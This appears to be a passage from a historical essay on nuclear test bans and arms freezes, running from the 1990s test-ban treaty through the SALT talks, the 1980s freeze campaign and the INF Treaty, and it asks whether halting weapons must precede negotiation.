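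Talks on a comprehensive test ban opened in Geneva in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a multilateral negotiating body. Two of the five recognised nuclear powers carried out tests during the talks.

| State | Halt | Tests during the talks |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | From October 1991 | 0 |
| United States | From October 1992 | 0 |
| Britain, which used the American site | From October 1992, in effect | 0 |
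| France | April 1992 to September 1995, and again from January 1996 | 6 |
| China | From 30 July 1996 | 6 |

President Jacques Chirac ended the French halt for what he called a final series of tests, which he cut short amid worldwide protests. France and China wanted data before a ban closed their test sites, much as the superpowers had in 1958. This time, however, the rush had a definite end, because in May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had called for a test ban by 1996. That August, France and the United States both said they would accept a ban on nuclear explosions of any size.

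India blocked the finished text of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took it to the United Nations. The General Assembly approved it on 10 September 1996, and it opened for signature two weeks later, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*.

All five powers had therefore stopped testing when they signed, which literally fits the claim that a freeze must come first. But China had stopped only eight weeks earlier, when the negotiations were nearly finished. The talks had continued through a dozen tests by two participants, so a complete halt was not a condition for negotiating.

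The American and Russian halts may also have helped indirectly, by letting officials judge from experience whether they could accept a permanent ban. By 1996 both countries' weapons laboratories had gone several years without a test explosion, and the American ones were developing computer simulations and experiments to replace tests. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because the end of the Cold War made both the halts and the treaty easier.

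### Kept but not in force

The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it. These states had nuclear weapons or might have been able to make them. By Kommersant's count, 35 have ratified. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999. Any of the 44 can therefore block the treaty from entering into force, and each state that has not ratified can wait for the others to do so first.

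Most states have nevertheless stopped testing. Since India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea has openly done so, six times between 2006 and 2017. Part of the reason is legal. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's preparatory commission, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the 188 signatories have already committed to respecting the treaty's purpose (Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*).

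Self-interest also gives the United States a reason not to resume testing. It conducted more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), so it has more test data than any other country. Experts in Losey's *Experts* (2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up.

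A government that tested openly would also expect to be caught. The treaty's monitoring network, now more than 90% complete, will have 337 stations and laboratories, 32 of them in Russia. Floyd says it can detect a 500-ton explosion anywhere on Earth, half the 1,000 tons its designers aimed to detect. Eisenhower was troubled by a figure 40 times as large, 20 kilotons, but he was considering a smaller network that nobody had yet built.

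The network cannot fully verify the treaty's ban, which covers nuclear explosions of any size. Floyd accepts that the network will never detect yields near zero. A tester can also muffle a larger explosion by *decoupling*, which means setting it off in a big underground cavity so that less energy passes into the surrounding rock. The treaty allows inspectors to investigate doubtful cases, but only after it enters into force. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed such an inspection in Namibia in 2026.

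Restarting tests has become slower, at least in the United States. In the late 2010s, US planners estimated that a simple underground test would take six to ten months to prepare, a fully instrumented one two to three years, and a test of a new kind of weapon about five years. In 1961 the country had prepared a test series in two weeks, though a poor one. A state that needed years to prepare a useful test would give its rivals much more warning, if they could see the preparations. But long preparation times also worry officials when they suspect that a rival can move faster.

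### American statements since October 2025

At the end of October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, note that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that some people took the order to mean missile flights. Later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify what the order meant.

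In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said that the United States would return to testing, though not to huge explosions in the atmosphere. He added that future talks with rivals might well cover testing and "some means of verification", according to *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reported that he called testing, arms control and deterrence "mutually reinforcing" at a military symposium. He wants to prepare tests and pursue agreements together, which is close to the opposite of freezing first.

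Yeaw alleges that China and Russia are already testing at low yields. He says seismic data from Kazakhstan point to a small underground explosion in China in June 2020, which China denies. *ZDA načrtujejo obnovitev jedrskih poskusov* (2026) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, found no convincing evidence, and that Floyd's organisation found no event that matched a nuclear test, although it could have missed a very small one. Mediafax's *SUA evaluează reluarea testelor nucleare. Ce spune oficialul Departamentului de Stat* reports that Thomas DiNanno, a more senior State Department official, told senators that not testing would be an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States. Komer made much the same argument in May 1961.

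By mid-November 2026 the United States had not carried out a nuclear explosion, and DiNanno had said that it had not decided what form any test programme would take. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). The charge was placed in a large cavity about 300 metres down to imitate a decoupled explosion, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. In November the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov said that Russia would respond in proportion if any other state tested. He thought it too optimistic to rule out a return to testing.

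Nuclear powers can allow more checking before the treaty enters into force. The Arms Control Association wants them to agree on voluntary measures at their test sites, which it and other groups first proposed in 2005. Such measures would address a weakness of both the 1958 and 1990s halts, that a state can honour a ban on explosions and still be unable to prove it.

The later halt has lasted ten times as long as the earlier one, even though France and China joined it late. In both periods testing stopped before there was a treaty, so the order of events does not explain the difference. Better detection, slower restarts and a smaller military benefit from new tests explain more of it. The long halt may have hindered the treaty, because governments that already have most of the benefits of a ban have less reason to push for ratification. Without ratification, inspectors cannot visit the Chinese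 site, and the argument over June 2020 remains unsettled.

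## Long-range missiles: freeze proposals and the SALT talks, 1964–79

The Partial Test Ban Treaty did not limit the missiles and bombers that would carry nuclear warheads to their targets. On 21 January 1964, less than six months after the signing, the new American president, Lyndon Johnson, proposed to freeze them. In *Statement by the President on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference* (1964), he asked both sides to explore a halt in the "numbers and kinds" of their strategic vehicles, meaning those with the range to strike the other superpower and those that defend against such a strike.

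The Soviet Union rejected a freeze, but in 1972 it signed an agreement that froze missile launchers for five years. By then the United States had learned to put several warheads on one missile, so a freeze on launchers no longer limited the number of warheads.

### Johnson's proposal

In 1964 the United States had roughly 800 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles that can reach another continent. The Soviet Union had about 200. The United States was also well ahead in submarine-launched missiles and long-range bombers.

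Johnson's officials had not worked out the details of the freeze when he announced it. It came out of an argument over a 30% cut in delivery vehicles, which the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had wanted to propose but could not get approved. Officials then disagreed over how far they could rely on their own intelligence to check Soviet compliance, and the agency was more willing than the CIA or the Defense Department to do without inspectors. They never settled how to treat missile defences, or how many replacement missiles and test flights to allow. They also expected the talks to take three or four years. A freeze of this kind therefore had to be negotiated like any other treaty, and both sides would have gone on building weapons in the meantime.

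Soviet diplomats complained that the freeze left out shorter-range missiles and would permit a nuclear force that NATO was planning. When the Americans explained in August 1964 how they wanted to verify the freeze, the Soviet side called the inspections excessive. The Soviet ambassador had already described his government's traditional policy as "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. He was talking about closed reactors, but the principle also applied to a freeze, since a freeze involves no disarmament.

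The two sides might have been able to solve the inspection problem. One Soviet delegate hinted privately that something could be done if the Americans dropped their demand for inspection, and Khrushchev had remarked in 1963 that both sides could now photograph each other from satellites. The imbalance in numbers was a more serious obstacle. According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, the Soviet government said the proposal would freeze it into strategic inferiority. It would have had to stop at about a quarter as many land-based missiles as the United States had.

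### The Soviet build-up

The Soviet Union chose to catch up. In December 1966 a draft Pentagon memorandum forecast that the Soviet Union would have at most about 550 ICBM launchers by mid-1968, but it passed 700 during 1967. A 1968 news report, reposted as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), said unofficial estimates in Washington were that the Soviet Union had about as many ICBMs as the United States, roughly a thousand, though it still had far fewer submarine missiles.

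By then the United States had chosen to stop expanding its land-based missile force at 1,054, and the Soviet Union had built past that number. The American halt was not a freeze, because the country was still replacing older missiles with better ones.

In December 1966 Johnson suggested negotiating a freeze on both offensive and defensive weapons, and the following June he repeatedly raised strategic arms with the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, at a meeting in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin changed the subject each time. According to Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016), the Soviet leaders wanted to negotiate only after they had reached parity. In June 1968, with parity close, Kosygin wrote that his government was ready to discuss strategic arms in more concrete terms.

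The Soviet Union thus built first and negotiated afterwards. This had a disadvantage for the Soviet Union too, because its growing forces gave the Americans a reason to develop new weapons.

### Several warheads on one missile

The new weapon was the MIRV ("multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle"), a missile that carries several warheads and sends each to a separate target. After the main rocket burns out, a small upper stage keeps adjusting its course and releases the warheads one by one. The American Minuteman III carried three, according to *Preponderance Lost*.

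MIRVs increase the advantage of attacking first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would have to fire 2,000 missiles, twice as many as it owns. With three warheads per missile, it needs only 667, so it could destroy the whole opposing force and still have 333 missiles left. Its opponent has the same advantage if it fires first, so in a crisis both sides have a reason to fire before their own missiles are hit. This assumes the warheads are accurate, and not all early MIRVs were.

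Johnson approved the American programme in 1965 as a hedge against Soviet missile defences, since three warheads per missile might overwhelm a defence that could stop only one. The memorandum *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, on American forces for the fiscal years 1967 to 1971, warned that the Soviet Union could pose a much more severe threat if it copied the technology and combined it with missile defences. McNamara, still defence secretary, opposed the programme for a similar reason. In January 1967, State Department experts proposed a ban on testing any new kind of strategic weapon.

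The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that a ban on MIRV tests would need inspectors on Soviet soil. The intelligence agencies were more confident that they could monitor flight tests than anything that came later. In a flight test, the warheads separate and come down in different places, and radar can follow them. Once the missile is in its silo, a satellite photograph shows only the lid. Even with the lid open, a missile with three warheads under its nose cone looks much like a missile with one. Inspectors would have to count the warheads on site, which the Soviet Union would not allow.

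A ban therefore had to come before either side had finished its tests. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven Minuteman missiles with MIRVs, and it planned 21 more flights over the next twelve months. If both sides had stopped that June, the United States could have resumed testing quickly, but judging by that schedule, Soviet radars could have watched several months of flights, perhaps a year's worth, before the weapon was ready. By the summer of 1970 the Americans had completed their tests, and the Soviets could no longer count on this warning.

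### Chances to stop, 1968–70

The first American MIRV test took place on 16 August 1968, as the two governments were preparing to open the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, seem to have been willing to consider a MIRV ban, but they kept it out of the American position to avoid a fight with the military. However, they instructed the delegates to refer the matter to Washington if the Soviet side proposed to halt MIRV tests. The talks did not open as planned, because Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia a few days after the test.

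Richard Nixon became president in January 1969 but did not start the SALT talks until November. He wanted Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War and tried to make progress on arms control depend on it. Missile tests continued during the delay. In April, Senator Edward Brooke of Massachusetts urged Nixon to propose an immediate mutual moratorium on them. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon that this would limit his options.

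In June Gerard Smith, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and was to lead the American delegation, proposed a broader plan called "Stop Where We Are". It would have frozen the number of ICBM launchers and banned MIRVs, mobile launchers and anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads. Smith argued that each side already had enough missiles to retaliate after any attack. Under the plan, he said, the Soviet Union would have to stop its rapid build-up, and the United States would not need MIRVs if there were no Soviet missile defences. He warned that restricting only some weapons would divert the arms race into those still permitted.

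His agency supported this with a forecast that by 1978 the Soviet Union could fit eight warheads to each of its largest missiles, the SS-9s. Four hundred SS-9s would then carry 3,200 warheads, enough to aim three at every American silo. Two members of Kissinger's own staff came to support the plan. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, agreed in June that a MIRV ban was in the American interest but had changed his mind by September, arguing that the United States could not monitor Soviet work on missile defences.

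The Joint Chiefs opposed the moratorium. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*, officials agreed that the Chiefs and the Defense Department would write a separate paper against the plan. The Chiefs argued that a moratorium "implies trust" in an unpredictable adversary and lacks the protections of a treaty. This was a reasonable objection to an open-ended promise, especially after the Soviets resumed nuclear tests in 1961, but it was less convincing against a halt to missile test flights that American radars could track.

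Nixon forbade Smith to offer the plan. When exploratory talks opened in Helsinki in November, he also forbade the delegation to ask what the Soviet side thought about MIRVs. The Soviet delegates did not mention them either. Smith suspected they thought Congress would force the Americans to raise the subject.

In 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for Brooke's resolution, which asked the president to propose an immediate mutual suspension of strategic weapons. Accounts differ on what was to be suspended. The National Academies quote the resolution as covering "further development", while Kissinger's memoirs give "deployment". A suspension of deployment alone would have allowed test flights to continue. The resolution was advisory, so Nixon was free to ignore it.

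The two delegations finally exchanged terms on MIRVs in April 1970.

| | Flight tests | Production | Deployment | Inspectors on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American offer | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet offer | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

Each offer suited the side that made it. The American terms would have let the United States keep making and storing MIRVs, which it had already tested, while preventing Soviet engineers from carrying out their first test. Under the Soviet terms, those engineers could have caught up, and the Americans would have had no good way to tell whether Soviet factories were making MIRVs. Kieninger argues that Kissinger meant the American offer to satisfy the Senate and its demand for inspectors to ensure that the Soviet Union refused.

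Nixon's outside advisers on arms control complained at the time. Their chairman, John McCloy, wrote to Nixon in May and June that American intelligence could monitor a ban on MIRVs and ABM systems without inspectors, and that if the MIRV ban was dropped from the package, it probably could not be negotiated later.

### Would Moscow have agreed?

In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kissinger wrote that the Johnson administration had started the MIRV programme and the Nixon administration had made it irrevocable. He explained that Congress was funding no other new offensive weapon while the Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly, and that officials doubted Soviet warheads would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos. He also gave as a reason that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban.

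A member of the American delegation gave the Boston broadcaster WGBH a different account. Senior Soviet officials had told him they believed their government would have accepted a ban on tests, even though this meant living with an American lead. The delegation asked Washington for permission to add a production ban to its offer, while keeping the demand for inspectors, but Washington refused. Without a production ban, he said, the United States could legally have built MIRVs by the thousand, so nobody could learn from the offer whether the Soviet Union was interested.

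Kissinger's argument about hints is weak, since Nixon had told the delegation not to raise the subject. The negotiator's evidence is also limited, because the Soviet officials were giving their opinion of what the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, would have decided. A ban would have required the Politburo to accept that only the United States had tested the weapon. In the only offer it made, the Soviet government kept its right to test. Brezhnev and his colleagues might well have insisted on a few test flights of their own before agreeing to a ban, as the nuclear powers insisted on nuclear tests before the test halts of 1958 and 1996.

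Kieninger, who is very critical of Nixon and Kissinger, accepts that nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have agreed to "Stop Where We Are". Soviet agreement was probably most likely in the first half of 1969, when the United States was ahead by a handful of test flights. There is better evidence that the United States failed to propose the freeze than that the Soviet Union would have accepted it.

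### How the talks produced a freeze

The Soviet Union was keener to limit missile defences. When the Americans suggested in April 1970 that each side might defend only its capital, the Soviet delegation quickly agreed, and in December it formally proposed a treaty on ABM systems alone, leaving offensive weapons for later. Nixon and Kissinger refused. The United States had stopped adding missiles and the Soviet Union had not, so a treaty on defences alone would have let the Soviet build-up continue.

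The United States had one thing to trade, its ABM programme, Safeguard. On paper, Safeguard was much more capable than the system around Moscow, and it had survived in the Senate by a single vote in August 1969. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger visited the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, without telling the secretaries of state and defence. According to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, he offered to accept an ABM agreement if neither side started building new ICBM launchers until they had formally agreed on limits for offensive weapons.

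The Politburo accepted this in principle in February, but the two men spent three more months on the wording. A central question was which agreement would come first. The Soviets wanted to complete the ABM treaty before turning to the offensive freeze, while Kissinger wanted to negotiate and sign the two together. Nixon announced the compromise on 20 May 1971. Before he briefed Congress, Kissinger warned him not to use the word "freeze", because it would sound like an earlier proposal by the Democratic senator Hubert Humphrey.

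Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed both agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one at a missile field. The Interim Agreement froze ICBM and submarine missile launchers for five years while the two governments worked on a permanent treaty. Each side could finish the silos it had already begun.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
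|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | About 1,600 |
| Submarine missile launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | About 2,350 |

Each side could also replace some old ICBMs with additional submarine missiles, up to a higher ceiling. The agreement did not limit bombers, in which the United States led, or the number of warheads on each missile.

Each side could check these numbers by satellite, without inspectors. A silo took many months to dig and equip, and the excavation showed clearly in photographs. Missile submarines were built in a few known shipyards, and their launch tubes could be counted when they put to sea. The two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers. But satellites could not count missiles in storage or warheads inside a nose cone.

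Neither government required a freeze before negotiating. Throughout the talks, the Soviet Union was building silos and submarines, and the United States was testing and installing MIRVs. SALT therefore contradicts the strict claim that a freeze must come first as clearly as the Washington conference does. The two governments negotiated the freeze itself, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1972 roughly what it had rejected in 1964. The most obvious reasons are its lead in launchers and the satellites that made inspectors unnecessary.

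The history of Safeguard also supports the view that a halt gives away bargaining power. The Soviet leaders accepted limits on their own missiles in order to stop that programme. If Congress had cancelled Safeguard in 1969, Kissinger would have had much less to offer Dobrynin. But the United States got nothing in return for halting the growth in its ICBM numbers. In May 1972 Marshall Wright, a deputy assistant secretary for congressional relations, predicted that the public would ask why the agreement allowed the Soviet Union more launchers. The true answer was that the Soviet Union had an active building programme and the United States did not, and he thought this would persuade about 5% of Americans.

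### The same launchers with more warheads

The United States had 1,710 long-range missiles. In June 1972 Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that they carried about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 on the Soviet side. That is about 3.5 warheads per American launcher and 1.6 per Soviet one. Haig was defending the agreement against conservative critics, so his totals call for some caution.

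By 1975 the United States had put Minuteman IIIs, with three warheads each, into 550 of its 1,054 missile silos. The other 504 still held missiles with one warhead each.

550 × 3 + 504 × 1 = 2,154

The number of warheads on American ICBMs doubled under the freeze, although the United States built no new silos. The increase on submarines was larger, because each new Poseidon missile could carry ten or more warheads.

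The United States had developed MIRVs to overwhelm a large Soviet missile defence. The ABM Treaty ruled out such a defence, but the MIRV programme went ahead because it had acquired another purpose. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the Interim Agreement confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. He said the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the life of the agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs too.

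That was about right for the five years, but the Soviet Union caught up with the technology faster than he had expected. It began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its ICBM force. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones, so each could eventually carry more warheads. In some intelligence projections, Soviet ICBMs would carry as many as 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s.

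### From Vladivostok to SALT II

Kissinger was worried about Soviet MIRVs well before the first ones were deployed. In March 1973 he told the American negotiator Alexis Johnson that unlimited Soviet MIRVs would create "an unbelievable strategic problem". Even equal numbers would not help, he said, because the side that struck first would still gain an advantage. Smith's agency had said much the same in 1969.

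In May Kissinger proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles for the rest of the Interim Agreement. The United States, whose tests were complete, would have kept the MIRVs it had. Brezhnev flatly rejected this, and in August Kissinger admitted privately that the American position was so cynical that he was embarrassed to present it. The following March he tried again, offering the Soviet Union more launchers overall if it accepted fewer with MIRVs. Brezhnev insisted on equal numbers of MIRVs. Kissinger complained that he had nothing left to offer and considered giving up a new bomber or a new missile submarine in exchange for Soviet restraint.

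Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford eventually agreed on a ceiling at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. Neither side had had any MIRVs in service in 1969. The ceiling was far above existing levels and left room for both programmes to continue for years.

Disputes over American cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber then delayed the treaty until June 1979, when President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna. It lowered the overall ceiling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 and allowed each side 1,200 ballistic missiles with MIRVs, of which no more than 820 could be ICBMs. No ICBM could carry more than ten warheads. If all 820 had carried ten, each side would have had 8,200 warheads on these missiles alone, although the treaty limited most existing types to fewer.

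The negotiators also found a way to count missiles with MIRVs without inspecting them. If either side had ever flight-tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, whatever it carried. The treaty still relied on test flights for verification, as the proposals of 1967 to 1969 had, but now the two sides could only count the missiles as they accumulated. A ban would have required both sides to dismantle hundreds of new missiles, with inspectors to confirm it.

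SALT II is hard to reconcile with the view that a freeze makes the next agreement easier. The launcher freeze of 1972 was in force when these talks began, and both governments kept observing it after it expired in 1977. Even so, they needed more than six years to reach a treaty, compared with two and a half for SALT I. The freeze limited launchers, which satellites could count, but it did not limit the number of warheads each missile carried, which worried both sides and kept growing.

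A moratorium on MIRV flights in 1969 might have done far more good than this wider freeze did. It would have needed no inspectors and would have stopped the weapon before the armed services and manufacturers on both sides had large forces to defend. This is a good argument for halting a new weapon early, at the stage that outsiders can observe. It does not follow that the superpowers had to halt everything else before they could talk, and the moratorium would have been useful even if the talks had then failed. Its weakness was that the United States was ahead and expected to stay ahead, so Nixon would have had to give up a visible advantage to avoid a danger that his own advisers placed almost a decade away.

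The US Senate never voted on SALT II. President Carter asked it to delay the debate after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. Both governments still said they would respect the treaty's main limits, and President Reagan, who had opposed the treaty, largely kept to them until 1986.

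## The freeze campaign and the missile treaties of the 1980s

While SALT II was stalling in the Senate, a defence researcher named Randall Forsberg drafted a much simpler proposal. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which she and three peace groups published in April 1980, asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, and to negotiate reductions afterwards. By 1982 the Call had grown into a mass movement, and Congress was voting on whether a freeze should come before reductions or after.

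The superpowers had no mutual freeze in force when they signed a 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of missile and a 1991 treaty that cut their long-range weapons.

### What the Call would have stopped

Several American peace groups already wanted the United States to halt its own weapons production. In December 1979, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both superpowers to stop. She explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral".

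Forsberg's version of the freeze, as the National Academies describe it, would have ended nuclear tests, the production of plutonium and uranium for weapons, the assembly of new warheads, and the testing, production and deployment of nuclear missiles. Neither side could have added aircraft designed mainly for nuclear attack. Each could have repaired its existing weapons, replaced a worn-out missile with another of the same type, and replaced an old submarine with a new one that carried existing missiles. Some reactors could have stayed open under safeguards to make tritium, a gas used in warheads, because half of any stock decays every 12 years.

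In the United States, the freeze would have stopped the MX, a large new intercontinental missile; the Trident II submarine missile; several cruise missiles; and the Pershing II, a missile meant for Europe. In the Soviet Union, it would have halted production of three types of intercontinental missile, the Backfire bomber and the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe. These lists come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Four Approaches to the Arms Race* (1981), which was sympathetic to the freeze but asked whether the two governments could agree on so much through announcements alone. It suggested that if they had to negotiate, they might prefer to tighten SALT II.

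In June 1982 nearly a million people joined an anti-nuclear march in New York. That autumn, nine of the ten states that voted on the freeze approved it. According to Wittner, support for the freeze averaged 72% in 1983 polls.

### Two resolutions in Congress

In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution for a freeze followed by reductions. Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner responded with a resolution that put reductions before a freeze, and President Reagan endorsed it. The Congressional Research Service (1982) traced the difference between the two resolutions to how each side saw the strategic balance.

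| Proposal | First step | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy–Hatfield, March 1982 | A negotiated freeze at current levels | Reductions |
| Jackson–Warner, March 1982 | Reductions to equal and much lower levels | A long-term freeze |
| Brezhnev, May 1982 | A freeze on strategic arms as soon as talks begin | An agreement to ban or restrict new types |
| House resolution, May 1983 | A negotiated freeze | Reductions within a set time, or the freeze ends |
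| Freeze campaign, December 1983 | A mutual halt to some tests and deployments | Talks on a full freeze, then on reductions |

Kennedy and Hatfield asked the American and Soviet governments to decide "when and how" to achieve a freeze, so weapons production would have continued during those talks. Brezhnev's proposal came closer to making a freeze a precondition, but he did not insist on it. The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) opened in June 1982 with no freeze in force.

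Jackson–Warner, which had 61 sponsors in the Senate, did not restrain new weapons until the two sides had agreed on equal reductions, as Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* pointed out. On 5 August 1982, after heavy lobbying by the White House, the House voted 204 to 202 against a resolution for a freeze followed by reductions and adopted the reductions-first version instead.

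The Democrats gained seats in November 1982, and on 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. Opponents had already attached many amendments. One, which passed by 221 to 203, would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a time the negotiators set, according to Papers Past's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. The Republican-controlled Senate set aside a freeze amendment by 58 to 40 on 31 October.

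None of these votes had the force of law, and some members voted for both the freeze and the MX. So in December 1983 the campaign decided to press Congress to cut off money for specific tests and deployments as long as the Soviet Union stopped the same activities. The campaign lost votes as a result, because members could no longer support both the freeze and the MX. In an interview with the broadcaster WGBH a few years later, Forsberg said that the next wave of the movement would insist on legislation and not be deflected by "lip service".

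### The arguments and the replies

Reagan said that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority", which a freeze would make permanent. The Soviet Union had made the same complaint about Johnson's freeze in 1964. Whether Reagan was right depended on what one counted. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), a critique from a conservative research institute, gave these figures:

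| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,052 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 520 | 989 |
| Bombers, including medium-range | 376 | 835 |
| Weight the missiles could carry (million pounds) | 3.3 | 12.0 |
| Warheads | About 9,000 | About 7,500 |

Freeze supporters pointed to the American lead in warheads, long-range bombers and cruise missiles, and said each side could destroy the other's cities many times over. The Federation of American Scientists noted that neither country could disarm the other, because neither could find the other's submarines at sea. This was a good answer on long-range weapons but was less convincing in Europe, where the Soviet Union had about 600 intermediate-range missiles and the United States had no comparable ones. "If you freeze first, Western Europe is left naked," Jackson argued.

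Supporters worried most about accurate new missiles that could destroy the other side's weapons in their silos. A country that feared such an attack might launch its own missiles on a false warning. The freeze's ban on missile tests would also have gradually made both sides less confident that a first strike would work. Critics replied that the Soviet Union already had such missiles, and that a freeze would protect them while forbidding the United States to build less vulnerable replacements. The freeze would also have left air defences and anti-submarine weapons unrestricted, so American bombers and submarines might have become easier to destroy. The House tried to fix this in 1983 by including both, which made the freeze harder to verify.

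The critics had a point about timing, because a freeze in 1982 would have preserved the threat to missile silos that a halt to MIRV tests in 1969 could have prevented.

Opponents of the freeze also feared losing leverage. Reagan wrote to the House before its 1982 vote that the freeze resolution would "seriously undercut our negotiating position". The Heritage Foundation argued that the Soviet Union had accepted limits on missile defences in 1972 to stop a better American system, and had agreed to talks on European missiles only after NATO decided to deploy its own. By this reasoning, the Soviet Union would have no reason to accept cuts if a freeze left it ahead.

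The House's time limit partly addressed this objection, since the Soviet Union would have known that American programmes could restart if it refused to reduce its arsenal. But the threat would have worked only if the United States kept its factories and design teams ready. The Soviet Union would probably have done the same, so each side would have had less warning if the other resumed production.

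Freeze supporters argued that a complete halt was easier to verify than a ceiling. If all production was banned, any new missile would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to count new missiles or decide which were legal. The plants that made weapons material were large, and American intelligence already watched them. A few secret warheads would have added little to the 20,000 to 30,000 on each side. The administration replied that even intrusive inspections could not reliably detect warhead assembly or the production of small missiles. Aircraft and cruise missiles that could carry either nuclear or conventional weapons made verification harder.

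An imperfectly verified freeze could still have been much better than none. Halperin (1983), in *Arms Control*, recalled a conversation from 1968, when he was a Pentagon official. A military officer wanted to leave submarines out of a proposed freeze because the United States could not be sure of detecting every violation. The Soviet Union had about nine missile submarines and was expected to have 50 within ten years. Under a freeze, it could have added about three before the Americans were certain to notice. Halperin gave these numbers from memory.

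Finally, critics predicted that a comprehensive freeze would take years to negotiate, as SALT II had, and that the arms race would continue in the meantime. Supporters answered that SALT II and the test-ban talks had already done part of the work, and that a total ban needed fewer definitions than a partial one. Halperin suggested that it might be easier to stop everything first and then negotiate reductions. The reductions-first approach was no quicker. When the START talks broke off at the end of 1983, the administration had not settled how to verify its own proposal.

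### The INF Treaty

The freeze had its clearest test in Europe. The first Soviet SS-20 unit became operational in late 1977, according to the Wilson Center. Each missile carried three warheads, and its road-mobile launcher made it hard to hit. Under its dual-track decision of December 1979, NATO would deploy 572 American Pershing II and cruise missiles from 1983, and in the meantime the United States would try to negotiate limits on such weapons.

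Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, explains that the Soviet Union responded by offering a freeze, under which it would stop adding SS-20s if the United States cancelled all of its new missiles. The Soviet Union would have kept every SS-20 it already had. In November 1981 Reagan instead proposed the "zero option", under which the Soviet Union would scrap its intermediate-range missiles and the United States would cancel its deployment.

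In March 1982 Brezhnev declared a unilateral moratorium on medium-range missiles in the European part of the Soviet Union. The halt gave NATO little protection because it did not cover Soviet Asia, and road-mobile missiles there could later move west. When American missiles began to arrive in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks and the Soviet government ended its moratorium.

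The talks resumed in March 1985 and made progress from 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, first offered to remove the missiles from Europe while keeping some in Asia. He then offered to include shorter-range missiles, and finally accepted a worldwide ban. On 8 December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which prohibited all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States destroyed 846 missiles. Woolf puts the Soviet total at about 1,750, though the usual final count is 1,846.

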